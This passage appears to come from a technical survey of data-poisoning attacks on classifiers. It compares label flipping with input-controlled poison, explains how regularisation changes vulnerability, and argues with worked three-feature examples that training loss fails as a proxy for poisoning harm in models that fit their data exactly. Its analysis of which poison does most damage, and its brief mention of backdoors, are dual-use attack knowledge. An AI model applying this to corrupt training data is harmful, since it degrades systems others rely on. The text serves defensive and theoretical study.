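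The result is easy to explain if the attacker chose the false labels at random. The false labels for each digit would then be split among nine alternatives, so the true label would still be about nine times as common as any single false one. Lu and colleagues do not specify how they flipped the labels in this experiment. Elsewhere they used a fixed rule that replaces the digit *y* with 10 − *y*, so that every 3 becomes a 7. At this scale, that rule would make one false label about as common as the true one for most digits, and a simple majority could not explain such a small loss of accuracy.

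The tests with 3% poison used the fixed rule. It lowered accuracy by 1.52 percentage points for logistic regression, but by only 0.05 for the three-layer network and 0.01 for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the flipped labels lowered accuracy by 0.45 points for a small convolutional network and 0.16 for a deeper network. Logistic regression may have lost more accuracy than the networks because a linear model has a single boundary between each pair of classes. A group of consistently wrong labels shifts that boundary for every input, whereas a network may be able to limit the change to a small region.

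More careful selection did not make label flipping much stronger. Koh and colleagues tried an existing attack that selects mislabelled points which the clean model fits badly and the poisoned model fits well, as the inequality above requires. They even let the attacker take emails from the test set and used only the filter based on distance from the class centres. With 3% poison, the attack raised the test error on Enron by about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 for the attacks that also controlled the contents of the emails.

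Hoang offers a geometric explanation. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Clean points therefore pull the model in many different directions, and each contributes only a little to the right answer. An attacker who controls the inputs can line up all the poisoned points in one direction, so that each has roughly the effect of √*D* clean points, where *D* is the number of dimensions. An attacker who can only change labels is limited to the directions in the clean data and lacks this advantage.

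Hoang proves a related result for linear and logistic regression with two well-known defences, which limit the influence of any single point on each training step. Poison can still make any chosen model a stationary point of training once the number of parameters, *D*, is at least 169 times the square of the ratio of clean to poisoned points. With one poisoned point for every 100 clean ones, that is about 1.7 million parameters. The proof assumes that clean inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, which is not true of emails. For Enron, which has 5,116 dimensions, the argument would make label flipping about 70 times weaker than an attack with full control of the inputs, but the measured gap was closer to a factor of ten.

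### Regularisation

Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large parameters could make a model more vulnerable to poisoning, even though such a penalty reduces the effect that any one training point can have on the model. They built their attacks for a victim model trained on Enron data with a penalty strength λ of 0.09, and then varied the victim's actual λ from 0.009 to 0.9. With the filter based on distance from the class centres, the test error generally rose as the penalty became stronger.

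This filter depends only on where the points lie, so it removed the same points at every value of λ, and the change in test error must have come from training. Koh and colleagues argue that a strongly regularised model has more difficulty fitting the clean data and the poison together, and that test error rises when it fits the clean data less well. They infer that their attacks do not exploit overfitting, because stronger regularisation would have weakened attacks that did.

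The effect varied a lot between attacks. At λ = 0.009, the attack that followed the gradient of test loss produced an error below 10%, about half its error at the λ it was designed for. The improved min-max attack still reached 22%, so weaker regularisation hardly helped against it. With the loss-based filter, a stronger penalty sometimes helped the victim, because some poisoned points then had too high a loss to escape detection. The test errors that Koh and colleagues report at each λ include any error that a strong penalty would cause on clean data alone, so some of the rise at λ = 0.9 may be ordinary underfitting.

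Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They trained pairs of classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using the same algorithm but different amounts of regularisation within each pair. They then poisoned each classifier's training data to maximise its loss on separate validation data. The weakly regularised classifier in each pair was more vulnerable. At 5% poison, the difference was statistically significant for all four types of classifier: linear support vector machines, support vector machines with curved boundaries, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. In a second experiment, on photographs of faces, it was significant for all but logistic regression.

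They explain this by how sensitive the victim model is to small changes in the poison. In a support vector machine, the effect of moving a poisoned point is proportional to the weight that training gives it. This weight is larger when regularisation is weak, so the attacker can do more damage with smaller changes. The poisoned digits they made for weakly regularised models looked almost unaltered, while those for strongly regularised models were visibly distorted.

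The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement.

| | Koh and colleagues | Demontis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Enron emails | handwritten eights and nines |
| Clean training points | 4,137 | 500 |
| Input dimensions | 5,116 | 784 |
| Poison | 3% of the clean data | up to 20% of the training set |
| Filter | yes | none |
| Attack when regularisation changes | stays the same | rebuilt for each model |

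Koh and colleagues point to the missing filter and to the small number of training points relative to the dimension. The second difference is small, since Demontis and colleagues had 0.64 clean points per dimension and Enron has 0.81. The filter seems more important. Without one, the attacker can use any valid image, including very unusual ones, so a penalty that limits the influence of individual points has more to protect against. A filter removes the most extreme points, so the attacker has to rely on many moderate points that all pull in the same direction.

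It also matters whether the attack is rebuilt for each model. Demontis and colleagues measured how much damage an attack designed for each model could do. At λ = 0.009, Koh and colleagues' victim faced an attack designed for a penalty ten times as strong. Weak regularisation might have looked much worse if the attacker had known the victim's penalty. But this kind of mismatch cannot explain why the error rose when the victim's penalty was stronger than the attacker expected.

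The two studies also tested different ranges of regularisation. Demontis and colleagues set its strength with a parameter *C*, which multiplies the summed loss, so a larger *C* means weaker regularisation, the opposite of λ. For 500 training points, their two linear support vector machines, with *C* = 0.01 and *C* = 100, correspond to λ of about 0.2 and 0.00002. This conversion is this text's own and is only approximate, because pixel values and word counts have different scales. The strongly regularised model falls within the range that Koh and colleagues tested, while the weakly regularised model's λ is 450 times smaller than their lowest value. Both findings could be correct if poisoning does the most harm at the two extremes and less in between.

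Later work supports a middle value of λ. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) studied logistic regression and neural networks whose victim adjusts λ in response to the poison. The victim picks the λ that gives the lowest loss on a small trusted dataset, and the attacker, knowing this, tries to maximise the same loss. A fixed λ that was too high reduced accuracy even without an attack, while one that was too low left the model vulnerable to attack. When the victim chose λ using the trusted data, λ rose with the amount of poison and the attack did less damage.

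On this view, experiments that fix λ in advance exaggerate what an attacker can do. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), from the same line of work, had already made this point. The benefit depends on having clean data to check against, because ordinary cross-validation, which tests on each part of the training set in turn, would leave poison in the parts used for testing. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say they cannot compare their results directly with those of Koh and colleagues because the threat models differ.

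Research on backdoor attacks is similarly divided. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), penalising the model's sensitivity to its inputs made backdoors less successful but also lowered test accuracy. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found no consistent trend across all penalty strengths, but a stronger penalty tended to help the attacker at settings the authors considered reasonable. Neither result settles the question for availability attacks.

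Koh and colleagues' inference about overfitting is best limited to the attacks and the range of λ that they tested. It has some independent support there, since their attacks still raised the test error substantially when the attacker had only training data. The inference does not rule out attacks that exploit overfitting in more flexible models or with much weaker penalties.

Greater flexibility can also protect a model. Demontis and colleagues made poison for strongly regularised linear models and tested it on random forests and neural networks, which both proved fairly robust. They suggest that these models have enough capacity to fit the unusual poisoned points without changing how they classify the other training points. In that case, poison loss and clean loss would both be low, and the attack would barely raise the combined training loss.

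## Why training loss stops responding when a model can fit any training set

A model with enough spare capacity can fit both the clean points and the poison. Its training loss on the clean points is then close to zero whatever the attacker does, so this loss cannot serve as a proxy for test loss.

### A constant objective

Suppose the victim's model can fit every dataset that the attacker is able to produce. Training takes the combined loss to zero each time, and the attacker's problem becomes

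$$\max_{D_p}\;\min_{w}\; L(D_c \cup D_p,\, w) \;=\; \max_{D_p}\; 0 \;=\; 0.$$

Every choice of poison achieves this maximum, including correctly labelled points that do no harm. An attacker who compares two candidate sets by combined training loss will therefore always find them equal. The minimax loss **M** is also zero, which would certify the victim as completely safe if test loss were close to clean loss. But test loss is clean loss plus the generalisation gap, and the gap accounts for all the harm when clean loss is zero.

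For a regularised linear model, the direct effect of a poisoned point on the training loss was enough to tell the attacker how to adjust that point. When a model fits the training set exactly, small changes to the point have no direct effect to first order, because the slope of a squared error is proportional to the error, which is zero.

In the two-level problem, the attacker can still use the chain rule to find a direction to follow, though this takes considerable computation. If the attacker uses training loss instead, the chain rule gives no direction at an exact fit because the full derivative is zero. Lu and colleagues warn that the training-loss version "may be problematic" because it need not reflect the poison's influence on test data, and when a model can fit any training set, it reflects none of that influence.

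Some networks provably have this capacity. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) studies two-layer networks of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. If the network is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel, gradient descent from a random start reaches zero training loss, even if the labels are wrong. *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks* (Chen, 2025) constructs exact fits for deep networks without gradient descent. Its result covers "generic" training data, which excludes coincidences such as two identical inputs.

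### A three-feature example

In an invented example, a victim fits a linear model with three weights to two points. The true rule is *y* = *x*₁. The clean point is (1, 0, 0) with the correct label 1, and the attacker adds (0, *s*, 0) with label *c*. The correct label for the added point is 0, so *c* is the labelling error.

An exact fit needs *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = *c*/*s*, and leaves *w*₃ free. The victim takes the exact fit with the smallest norm (the shortest weight vector), which is (1, *c*/*s*, 0). Gradient descent arrives at the same answer if it starts from zero. Training loss is 0 for every *c* and every non-zero *s*. If the features of new data are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the test loss is

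$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2 = (c/s)^2.$$

| Poison label, *c* | Poison position, *s* | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 10,000 |

The damage comes from the short input. When *s* is 0.1, the model needs a weight of 10 on feature 2 to fit a change of 1 in the label. It then applies that weight to new inputs, where feature 2 is typically ten times larger. An attacker who could compute test loss would know to shrink *s*, but training loss is the same in every row.

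Training loss is also the same for every exact fit to a given poisoned dataset. The weights (1, *c*/*s*, *t*) fit both points exactly for any *t*, but their test loss is (*c*/*s*)² + *t*². The harm therefore depends on which exact fit the victim's algorithm returns.

An attacker who can change only the labels can do much less damage. *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer, 2020) studies smallest-norm exact fits when the inputs are drawn at random but an adversary may choose the label errors after seeing the inputs. For Gaussian inputs, norms that favour sparse or low-rank solutions, and sufficiently many parameters, the squared prediction error is at most a constant multiple of the average squared label error. The paper also proves that no other learning method can guarantee an error smaller by more than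 a constant factor. For the Euclidean norm, the general bound has an extra term that grows with the size of the true weights, but *On the robustness of the minimum $\ell_2$ interpolator* (2020) finds that the smallest-Euclidean-norm fit is also robust to adversarial label noise.

In the three-feature example with *c* = 1, the average squared label error is 0.5, but the test loss can be 100 or more. The theorem does not apply to this example because the attacker chose the input as well as the label.

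Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a related result for ReLU networks. Their learner picks at random from all the parameter settings that fit the training data to within a small tolerance. Suppose a network of width *w* and depth *d* could represent the true rule, the victim's network has width *W* and depth *D*, and an adversary corrupts *m* of the *n* labels. The probability of missing the true value on a new input by more than the tolerance is then at most of the order of

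$$\frac{W\,(wD + m)\,d}{n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit rises with *m*, while the training error stays within the tolerance for every *m*.

This upper limit on harm is usually loose, though. When a fixed fraction ε of labels is corrupt, the remaining term is roughly *W*ε. At a width of 100 and 3% corruption, that term is already 3, even before constants and logarithms, so the limit is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Madhow and Wang also acknowledge that their random learner is unrealistic. They use it to separate the network architecture's contribution to generalisation from the training algorithm's.

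### Identical inputs with conflicting labels

If an attacker copies a clean training input and gives the copy a wrong label, no model can fit both labels, so some training loss remains however large the model is. An attacker who maximises training loss alone will therefore tend to add such duplicates.

In the three-feature example, suppose the poison duplicates the clean input (1, 0, 0) but has label 0. The victim minimises training loss by setting *w*₁ = 0.5, which leaves a total squared error of 0.5 and a test loss of 0.25. The poison (0, 0.1, 0) with label 1 has an equally large labelling error but leaves no training loss and a test loss of 100. An attacker who chooses the poison with the higher training loss would therefore pick the first, although the second causes 400 times the test loss.

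If the attacker moves the duplicate poison point slightly, to (1, 0.01, 0) with label 0, the model can fit both points again, but only with a weight of −100 on feature 2. Training loss falls from 0.5 to 0, while test loss rises from 0.25 to 10,000.

Training loss is also a poor guide to which clean points an attacker should copy with the wrong label. With two classes and logarithmic loss, a flexible model does best on a clean point and its mislabelled copy by giving each label a probability of one half. The total loss on the pair is then about 1.39, whether the clean point is typical of its class or an outlier. Training loss does favour spreading the copies out, since three wrong copies of one point leave a total loss of 2.25 and one wrong copy of each of three points leaves 4.16. But mislabelled copies scattered across the data may have little effect on the model's predictions elsewhere.

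How far a dispute spreads depends on the model. In the linear example, changing *w*₁ alters the prediction for almost every input. Kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, can keep the effect local. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* uses it as a model of very wide networks and derives the effect of *m* poisoned copies at one location *z*, all with label *y*<sub>p</sub>. If the copies dominate the change in the prediction at an input *x*, that change is

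$$\Delta f(x) = k(x, z)\; y_p\; \frac{m}{n\lambda + k(z, z)\,m},$$

where *k* measures the similarity of two inputs, *n* is the number of training points and λ is the strength of the penalty on complex fits. For a common bell-shaped kernel, similarity is 1 at the poison itself, 0.61 one length scale away and 0.01 three length scales away, so the effect almost disappears. A linear kernel has no such decay.

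In the formula, extra copies bring the effect closer to its maximum. If *n*λ is 1 and *k*(*z*, *z*) is 1, one copy achieves half of the largest possible effect and nine copies achieve 90%. As λ approaches zero, a single copy achieves nearly all of it. The derivation assumes that the copies all have the same label. A correctly labelled clean point at the same place would weaken the effect further by pulling the prediction back towards the correct label.

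### Adding a ridge penalty

Many victims regularise their models, which gives the attacker's objective something to measure. Suppose the victim in the three-feature example minimises the sum of squared errors plus a ridge penalty, λ times the squared norm of the weights. With the original poison (0, *s*, 0), the two active weights can be solved separately, and the minimum is

$$\lambda\left[\frac{1}{1+\lambda} + \frac{c^2}{s^2+\lambda}\right].$$

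When λ is much smaller than *s*² and 1, this is approximately λ(1 + *c*²/*s*²), or λ times the squared norm of the exact fit. Poison that forces the model to use large weights makes this value high, and in this example large weights also ruin the predictions.

This works well only if the attacker includes the penalty in the objective. At λ = 0.001, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, the minimum is 0.092, but squared errors account for only 0.008 of it.

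The ranking is correct only while the victim model fits the poison. The table continues the example with λ = 0.001 and *c* = 1.

| *s* | Minimised loss plus penalty | Test loss with the penalty | Test loss of the exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 83 | 100 |
| 0.032 | 0.50 | 250 | 977 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 83 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1,000,000 |

As *s* shrinks, the penalised objective keeps rising, but the test loss peaks when *s* equals the square root of λ (about 0.032) and then falls. Below that point, fitting the poison would require such large weights that the victim mostly leaves it unfitted. The poison then has a high loss and little influence, as with the median.

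The penalty can also mislead an attacker when λ is tiny, because it penalises a large weight equally on every feature, while test loss depends on how much that feature varies. Suppose feature 2 has a variance of only 0.0001 in new data. With *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.1, the exact fit still has a weight of 10 on feature 2, but its test loss is 0.01 rather than 100. The poison (0, 0, 1) with label 1 acts on feature 3, whose variance is still 1, and gives a test loss of 1. At λ = 0.001 the penalised objective is 0.092 for the feature 2 poison and 0.002 for the feature 3 poison, so an attacker maximising this objective would choose the feature 2 poison, which does a hundredth as much harm.

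### Attacking a partly trained network

An attacker rarely trains a network to an exact fit before adjusting the poison. The back-gradient attack, for example, follows a limited number of training steps, an approach Lu and colleagues equate with unrolled gradient descent. That attack measures held-out loss, but if an attacker measured training loss after similarly limited training, the model would usually not have fully fitted the poison, so the loss would be above zero and have a gradient.

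The three-feature example, again with *c* = 1, shows what this gradient measures. Suppose the victim uses no penalty and runs gradient descent from zero on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1. Each step then multiplies the remaining error on the poisoned point by 1 − 0.1*s*². The error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 steps at *s* = 1, and after about 4,600 steps at *s* = 0.1. An attacker who checks after 100 steps finds a squared error of practically zero at *s* = 1 and 0.82 at *s* = 0.1. By 100,000 steps both errors are practically zero, and so is the gradient.

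So the attacker is mainly learning how to make the poison slow to fit. Slow poison is sometimes also harmful, as it is here if all the features have variance 1. But if feature 2 barely varies in new data, an attacker who goes by the loss at 100 steps will again choose it over feature 3 and do a hundredth of the final harm that feature 3 would have done. Even when slow poison could do a lot of harm, a short training run limits the damage. After 100 steps at *s* = 0.1, the weight on feature 2 is only 0.95, and with unit variance the test loss is 0.9. The test loss reaches 100 only if the victim keeps training.

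Duplicates also affect training speed. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* shows that the loss of its two-layer networks shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, and the guaranteed factor depends on how distinct the inputs are. Two nearly parallel inputs with conflicting labels can therefore slow training, although a sufficiently wide network will eventually fit both. Some of the delay may come from the network's depth rather than the data. Chen shows that adding layers can make gradient descent less efficient, even when the network can fit the data exactly.

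Longer training can strengthen a poisoning attack while improving the fit to the training data. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* reports this for a backdoor in deep networks trained with a penalty on sensitivity to their inputs. Extending training from 90 to 450 epochs (passes through the data) raised both training accuracy and the backdoor's success. A backdoor is a different kind of harm, but an attacker who preferred high training loss would have favoured the shorter run, where the backdoor was less successful.

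### Whether capacity bounds can restore the link

Uniform convergence connected clean loss to test loss for regularised linear models by limiting the gap between them, but the limits it usually gives for large networks are too weak to be informative. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes these limits as vacuous at practical scale, meaning that they allow any error rate.

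Considering only the models that training produces does not always fix this, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) show in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data, with one image per training step. As the dataset size *n* grew, test error fell roughly as *n*<sup>−0.43</sup>, but two well-known bounds on the generalisation gap rose at least as fast as *n*<sup>0.68</sup>, because the weight norms in their formulas grew with the dataset. The problem was less severe when each training step used more images.

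They then constructed a linear classifier for which no bound of this type can work. Each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal its class and a very large number of noise coordinates. One pass of gradient descent from zero learns the signal and also adds up the noise from all the training points. For a label of +1, the signal contributes 4 to the score. On a training point, the stored noise includes the point's own noise, which contributes about 32 more. On a new point, the stored noise is nearly perpendicular to the new noise and contributes little. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training point, this contribution is typically about 1 in size, so the classifier gets nearly all new points right.

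Reversing the sign of the noise in every training point makes the stored noise contribute −32 instead of +32, so the score is about −28 and the classifier gets every reversed point wrong. The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound can exclude a small share of possible datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model, and each model has its own bad dataset. The bound must therefore allow an error of nearly 100%, even if the class contains only models with tiny test error. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a trained two-layer ReLU network that separated two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions.

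*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates the result of an earlier paper, crediting it with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning. The earlier paper's theorem concerns constructed examples, and its authors say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation.

A more important limitation for poisoning is that the theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the loss on a dataset can be above test loss. A certificate against poisoning only has to guarantee that test loss is not far above clean loss. In Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, test loss is low and loss on the bad dataset is high, so their result doesn't rule out a one-sided guarantee, although they know of no easy way to make existing techniques one-sided. The three-feature example is more direct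 evidence against the proxy, because its clean loss is zero but its test loss is large.

Some informative generalisation bounds exist for large models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that those bounds cover compressed or otherwise altered versions of the networks, so they may not describe the original models. A bound tailored to an ordinary training run on clean data also may not cover a poisoned run, in which an attacker supplied some of the training points.

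### Replies based on surrogates and norms

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for some models that fit their data exactly, and prove that it fails for the smallest-norm fit in linear regression. Even when this fit's test loss approaches the lowest possible, that of the true rule, no uniform bound on the gap between training and test loss can settle at or below one and a half times that lowest loss. They instead apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a simpler model that resembles the trained one. For linear regression, the surrogate is the fit the victim would have obtained from noiseless labels. They then separately calculate how much the two models' test losses differ.

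Applying uniform convergence to a surrogate model helps explain why models that fit noisy data exactly can generalise, but it offers little support for using training loss as a proxy for poisoning damage. A natural surrogate for a poisoned model is the model trained without the poison. The damage is then the difference in test loss between the two models, which uniform convergence for the surrogate does not bound.

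Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, take a different route and consider only models with zero training loss and limited norm. For linear regression with Gaussian data, they prove that with high probability every exact fit with norm at most *B* satisfies

$$\text{test loss} \;\le\; (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

where Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the features and γ becomes small as *n* grows. The norm limit *B* must be at least the norm of the true weights. Koehler and colleagues also explain why this is compatible with earlier impossibility results by Peter Bartlett and Philip Long, which concern bounds that make no use of the fact that training loss is zero.

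The paper is about ordinary noise and does not apply its bound to poisoning, but the bound can cover poisoned models too. A model that fits both the clean points and the poison exactly also fits the clean points alone, so the bound covers it if the clean data meet the conditions and the model's norm is within the limit. With 1,000 clean points and 2,000 features of variance 1, the bound is roughly 2*B*². If poison raises the squared norm from 1 to 101, the upper bound on test loss rises from about 2 to about 202.

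For an exact fit of this kind, the norm can provide an upper bound on harm, as training loss did for regularised linear models. The ridge objective worked because, with a small λ, it is approximately λ times the squared norm. But the norm may not rank attacks correctly. The formula adds up the variances of all the features regardless of which ones have large weights, so an attacker who puts weight on a feature that barely varies makes the same mistake as before.

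### Calculating the effect on predictions

For some models, a researcher can skip training loss altogether and calculate how the poison changes the predictions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for changed labels in kernel regression, which matches infinitely wide networks trained with a regularised squared loss. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad a(x) = (Q + \lambda I)^{-1} q(x),$$

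where *Q* holds the similarities between training points and *q*(*x*) their similarities to the new input. The weights do not depend on the labels. With two classes, the fewest label changes that would reverse a prediction can be found by flipping the labels with the largest contributions first.

The smallest-norm fit in the three-feature example has the same form. Its prediction is *x*₁ × 1 + (*x*₂/*s*) × *c*, so at *s* = 0.1 the poisoned label *c* has a weight of 10*x*₂. This weight measures how much the label affects the prediction, even though the training loss is zero. The calculation is harder with a kernel and an attacker who can also move the inputs, because the weights change too.

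Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that if the losses vary smoothly and the clean data determine a single well-defined optimum, the increase in test loss is generally proportional to ε² when the poison fraction ε is small, so halving ε removes three quarters of the increase.

An overparameterised linear model can violate the second condition. In the three-feature example, the clean point leaves *w*₂ undetermined, so it does not counteract the poison. Even if the victim gave the poisoned point a weight of one millionth in the training loss, the smallest-norm exact fit would be the same, and its test loss would still be 100.

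Halder and colleagues also solve a less extreme model, ridge regression with a cap on the influence of each example. Its clean data are heavy-tailed, so rare examples carry much of the information. A high cap preserves that information but also gives poisoned examples more influence. With the best cap for each poison level ε, how fast the added test loss grows with ε depends on the ratio of features to training examples. When the tail parameter is 3, the added loss scales as ε<sup>0.6</sup> if that ratio is fixed, and as ε<sup>1.33</sup> if data are plentiful relative to features. Cutting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the added loss about 16-fold in the first case and 464-fold in the second.

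Part of the reason may be that some features have no clean examples to counter the poison. In a model where each clean example informs one randomly chosen feature, about 37% of features receive no clean example when there are as many examples as features and very little poison. A single poisoned point can determine the weight on any of those features.

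## When low training loss goes with rising test loss

A model that fits its training data almost perfectly may have a test loss close to the best achievable, or it may do no better than guessing. The outcome depends on how noisy the labels are, how large the model is relative to the dataset, and how training proceeds.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on two versions of CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and one with a random label for every image. They kept the architecture, optimiser and settings the same. A random label has no connection to its image, so learning it cannot help a network classify new images.

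| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

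Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Random labels lengthened training by only a small factor for the small Inception, the photograph classifier described earlier. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

An attacker who injects a few points cannot randomise a whole dataset, so partial randomisation is more relevant. Zhang and colleagues also randomised each label with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while test error rose steadily to 90%. Final training error was therefore useless for ranking these datasets by harm. The only difference during training was that noisier labels took longer to fit.

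Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this was a problem for classical theory. If the networks could in effect represent only simple rules, the generalisation gap would be small, so networks that were bound to make errors on new images would make errors on the training images too. The case for training loss as a proxy relies on the same reasoning. In these networks, however, the harm widened the generalisation gap instead of raising the training error.

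### Good and bad fits to the same data

Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained on different labels, but Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found a similar contrast between networks that had fitted the same labels. They first trained a network on randomly labelled copies of the training images, with some pixels blanked out, and then continued training it on the original images with the correct labels.

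On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 reached 100% training accuracy whether it started from ordinary random weights or from weights first trained on random labels. Its test accuracy was 84.8% in the first case and 56.0% in the second. Across the datasets and architectures tested, the difference in test accuracy was as large as 40 percentage points.

ResNet18's parameters moved much less in the second stage than in training from a random start. The distance moved was about 21% of the length of the final parameter vector after the random-label stage, compared with about 95% from a random start. Liu and colleagues suggest that training changed a bad model just enough to fit the correct labels.

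These runs used plain gradient descent. For runs from the bad start, adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, raised test accuracy to 89.0%. Data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped images, raised it to 89.4%. Augmentation plus a penalty on large parameters raised it to 94.2%, compared with 94.7% from a random start.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found it neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The experiments are compatible because they started training from different parameters. Zhang and colleagues started from random parameters, where even an unregularised network generalises fairly well. Liu and colleagues found that regularisation made a much larger difference when training started from a bad initialisation.

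This experiment shows that knowing the dataset and the final training accuracy is not enough to work out the test accuracy. It was not a data-poisoning attack, because the final training set was clean and the experimenters controlled the starting parameters.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

When labels are noisy, even the best possible predictor has some loss on new data, called the Bayes risk, *R*\*. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by what happens to their expected test loss as the training set grows at a fixed noise level.

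| Type of overfitting | Limit of test loss in regression | Limit of test error with *K* equally common classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | *R*\* | *R*\* | Smallest-norm linear regression with many weak features |
| Tempered | Finite, but above *R*\* | Between *R*\* and guessing | Neural networks trained to a perfect fit |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/*K*, the same as guessing | Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and no ridge penalty |

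When a model fits its training data perfectly and overfitting is benign, test loss exceeds training loss only by the Bayes risk, the lowest loss any method could achieve. When overfitting is tempered, the gap is larger and grows with the noise, and when it is catastrophic, the gap has no upper limit.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm exact fit is benign. Let λ<sub>*i*</sub> be the variance of the inputs along their *i*-th strongest direction, *k* the number of strong directions and σ² the variance of the label noise. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

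$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

to the test loss. *R* is an effective count of the weak directions, and equals their number if they all have the same variance. Overfitting is benign if there are few strong directions and very many weak ones compared with the number of examples, *n*. The total variance, divided by the largest single variance, must also be small compared with *n*.

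In a hypothetical example with 1,000 training points, the data has one direction with variance 1 and another 100,000 with variance 0.0001 each. Label noise with variance σ² then adds only about 0.011σ² to the test loss, up to a constant factor, because the model fits each wrong label by putting small weights on many directions that hardly affect new predictions. With only 2,000 weak directions, the same noise would add a substantial fraction of σ².

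The feature that barely varied in the three-feature example was harmless for the same reason. Bartlett and colleagues assume that labelling errors are random, but an attacker who controls the inputs can choose a direction that matters. Their result also requires the best linear rule to be correct on average for every input, and poison that follows a different rule from the clean data would usually break this condition. When the condition is broken, *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) finds that benign overfitting generally fails in linear regression.

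Mallinar and colleagues give a simple formula for the tempered case of kernel regression without a ridge penalty. A kernel's eigenvalues describe how readily it fits progressively more complicated patterns. If the *i*-th eigenvalue falls as *i*<sup>−α</sup>, with α above 1, the test loss approaches ασ², where σ² is the Bayes risk. If the eigenvalues fall much faster than any such power, the test loss grows without limit. A fixed ridge penalty brings the test loss down to σ². The derivation relies on a non-rigorous approximation, but simulations match it closely.

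The Laplace kernel, which behaves much like a very wide ReLU network, has α = (*d* + 1)/*d* for *d*-dimensional data. By this formula, its final test loss is 50% above the Bayes risk in two dimensions and 5% above it in 20 dimensions.

Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered overfitting in real networks. When they flipped a share of the training labels and trained to a perfect fit, error on clean test data rose roughly one percentage point for each percentage point of flipped labels. More training data did not remove the effect. The simplest interpolating classifier shows why this can happen. It copies the label of the nearest training point, so if 3% of training labels are wrong, about 3% of new inputs will have a mislabelled nearest neighbour.

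In Lu and colleagues' experiments, 3% label-flipped poison reduced the accuracy of neural networks by less than half a percentage point, possibly because the networks had not fully memorised the false labels. On a two-class version of MNIST, Mallinar and colleagues found that a network was benign after one epoch of training but tempered when trained to a perfect fit. The comparison is loose because Lu and colleagues flipped labels by a fixed rule and used other datasets.

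*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) argues that every model that fits noisy labels exactly has to store the same amount of noise, about 0.72 bits per example if 20% of labels in a two-class problem are wrong. Benign and tempered models differ only in how much of this noise affects their predictions on new inputs, which can't be measured on the training set.

Theorists are still working out which models fall into which group. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) studies linear regression in which the inputs vary far more in one direction than in the others. Overfitting in this setting can be tempered or catastrophic, depending on how large the extra variation is and whether the true rule uses that direction. For deep networks, the evidence in Mallinar and colleagues' paper is entirely experimental and comes from small and medium-sized datasets.

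### Double descent

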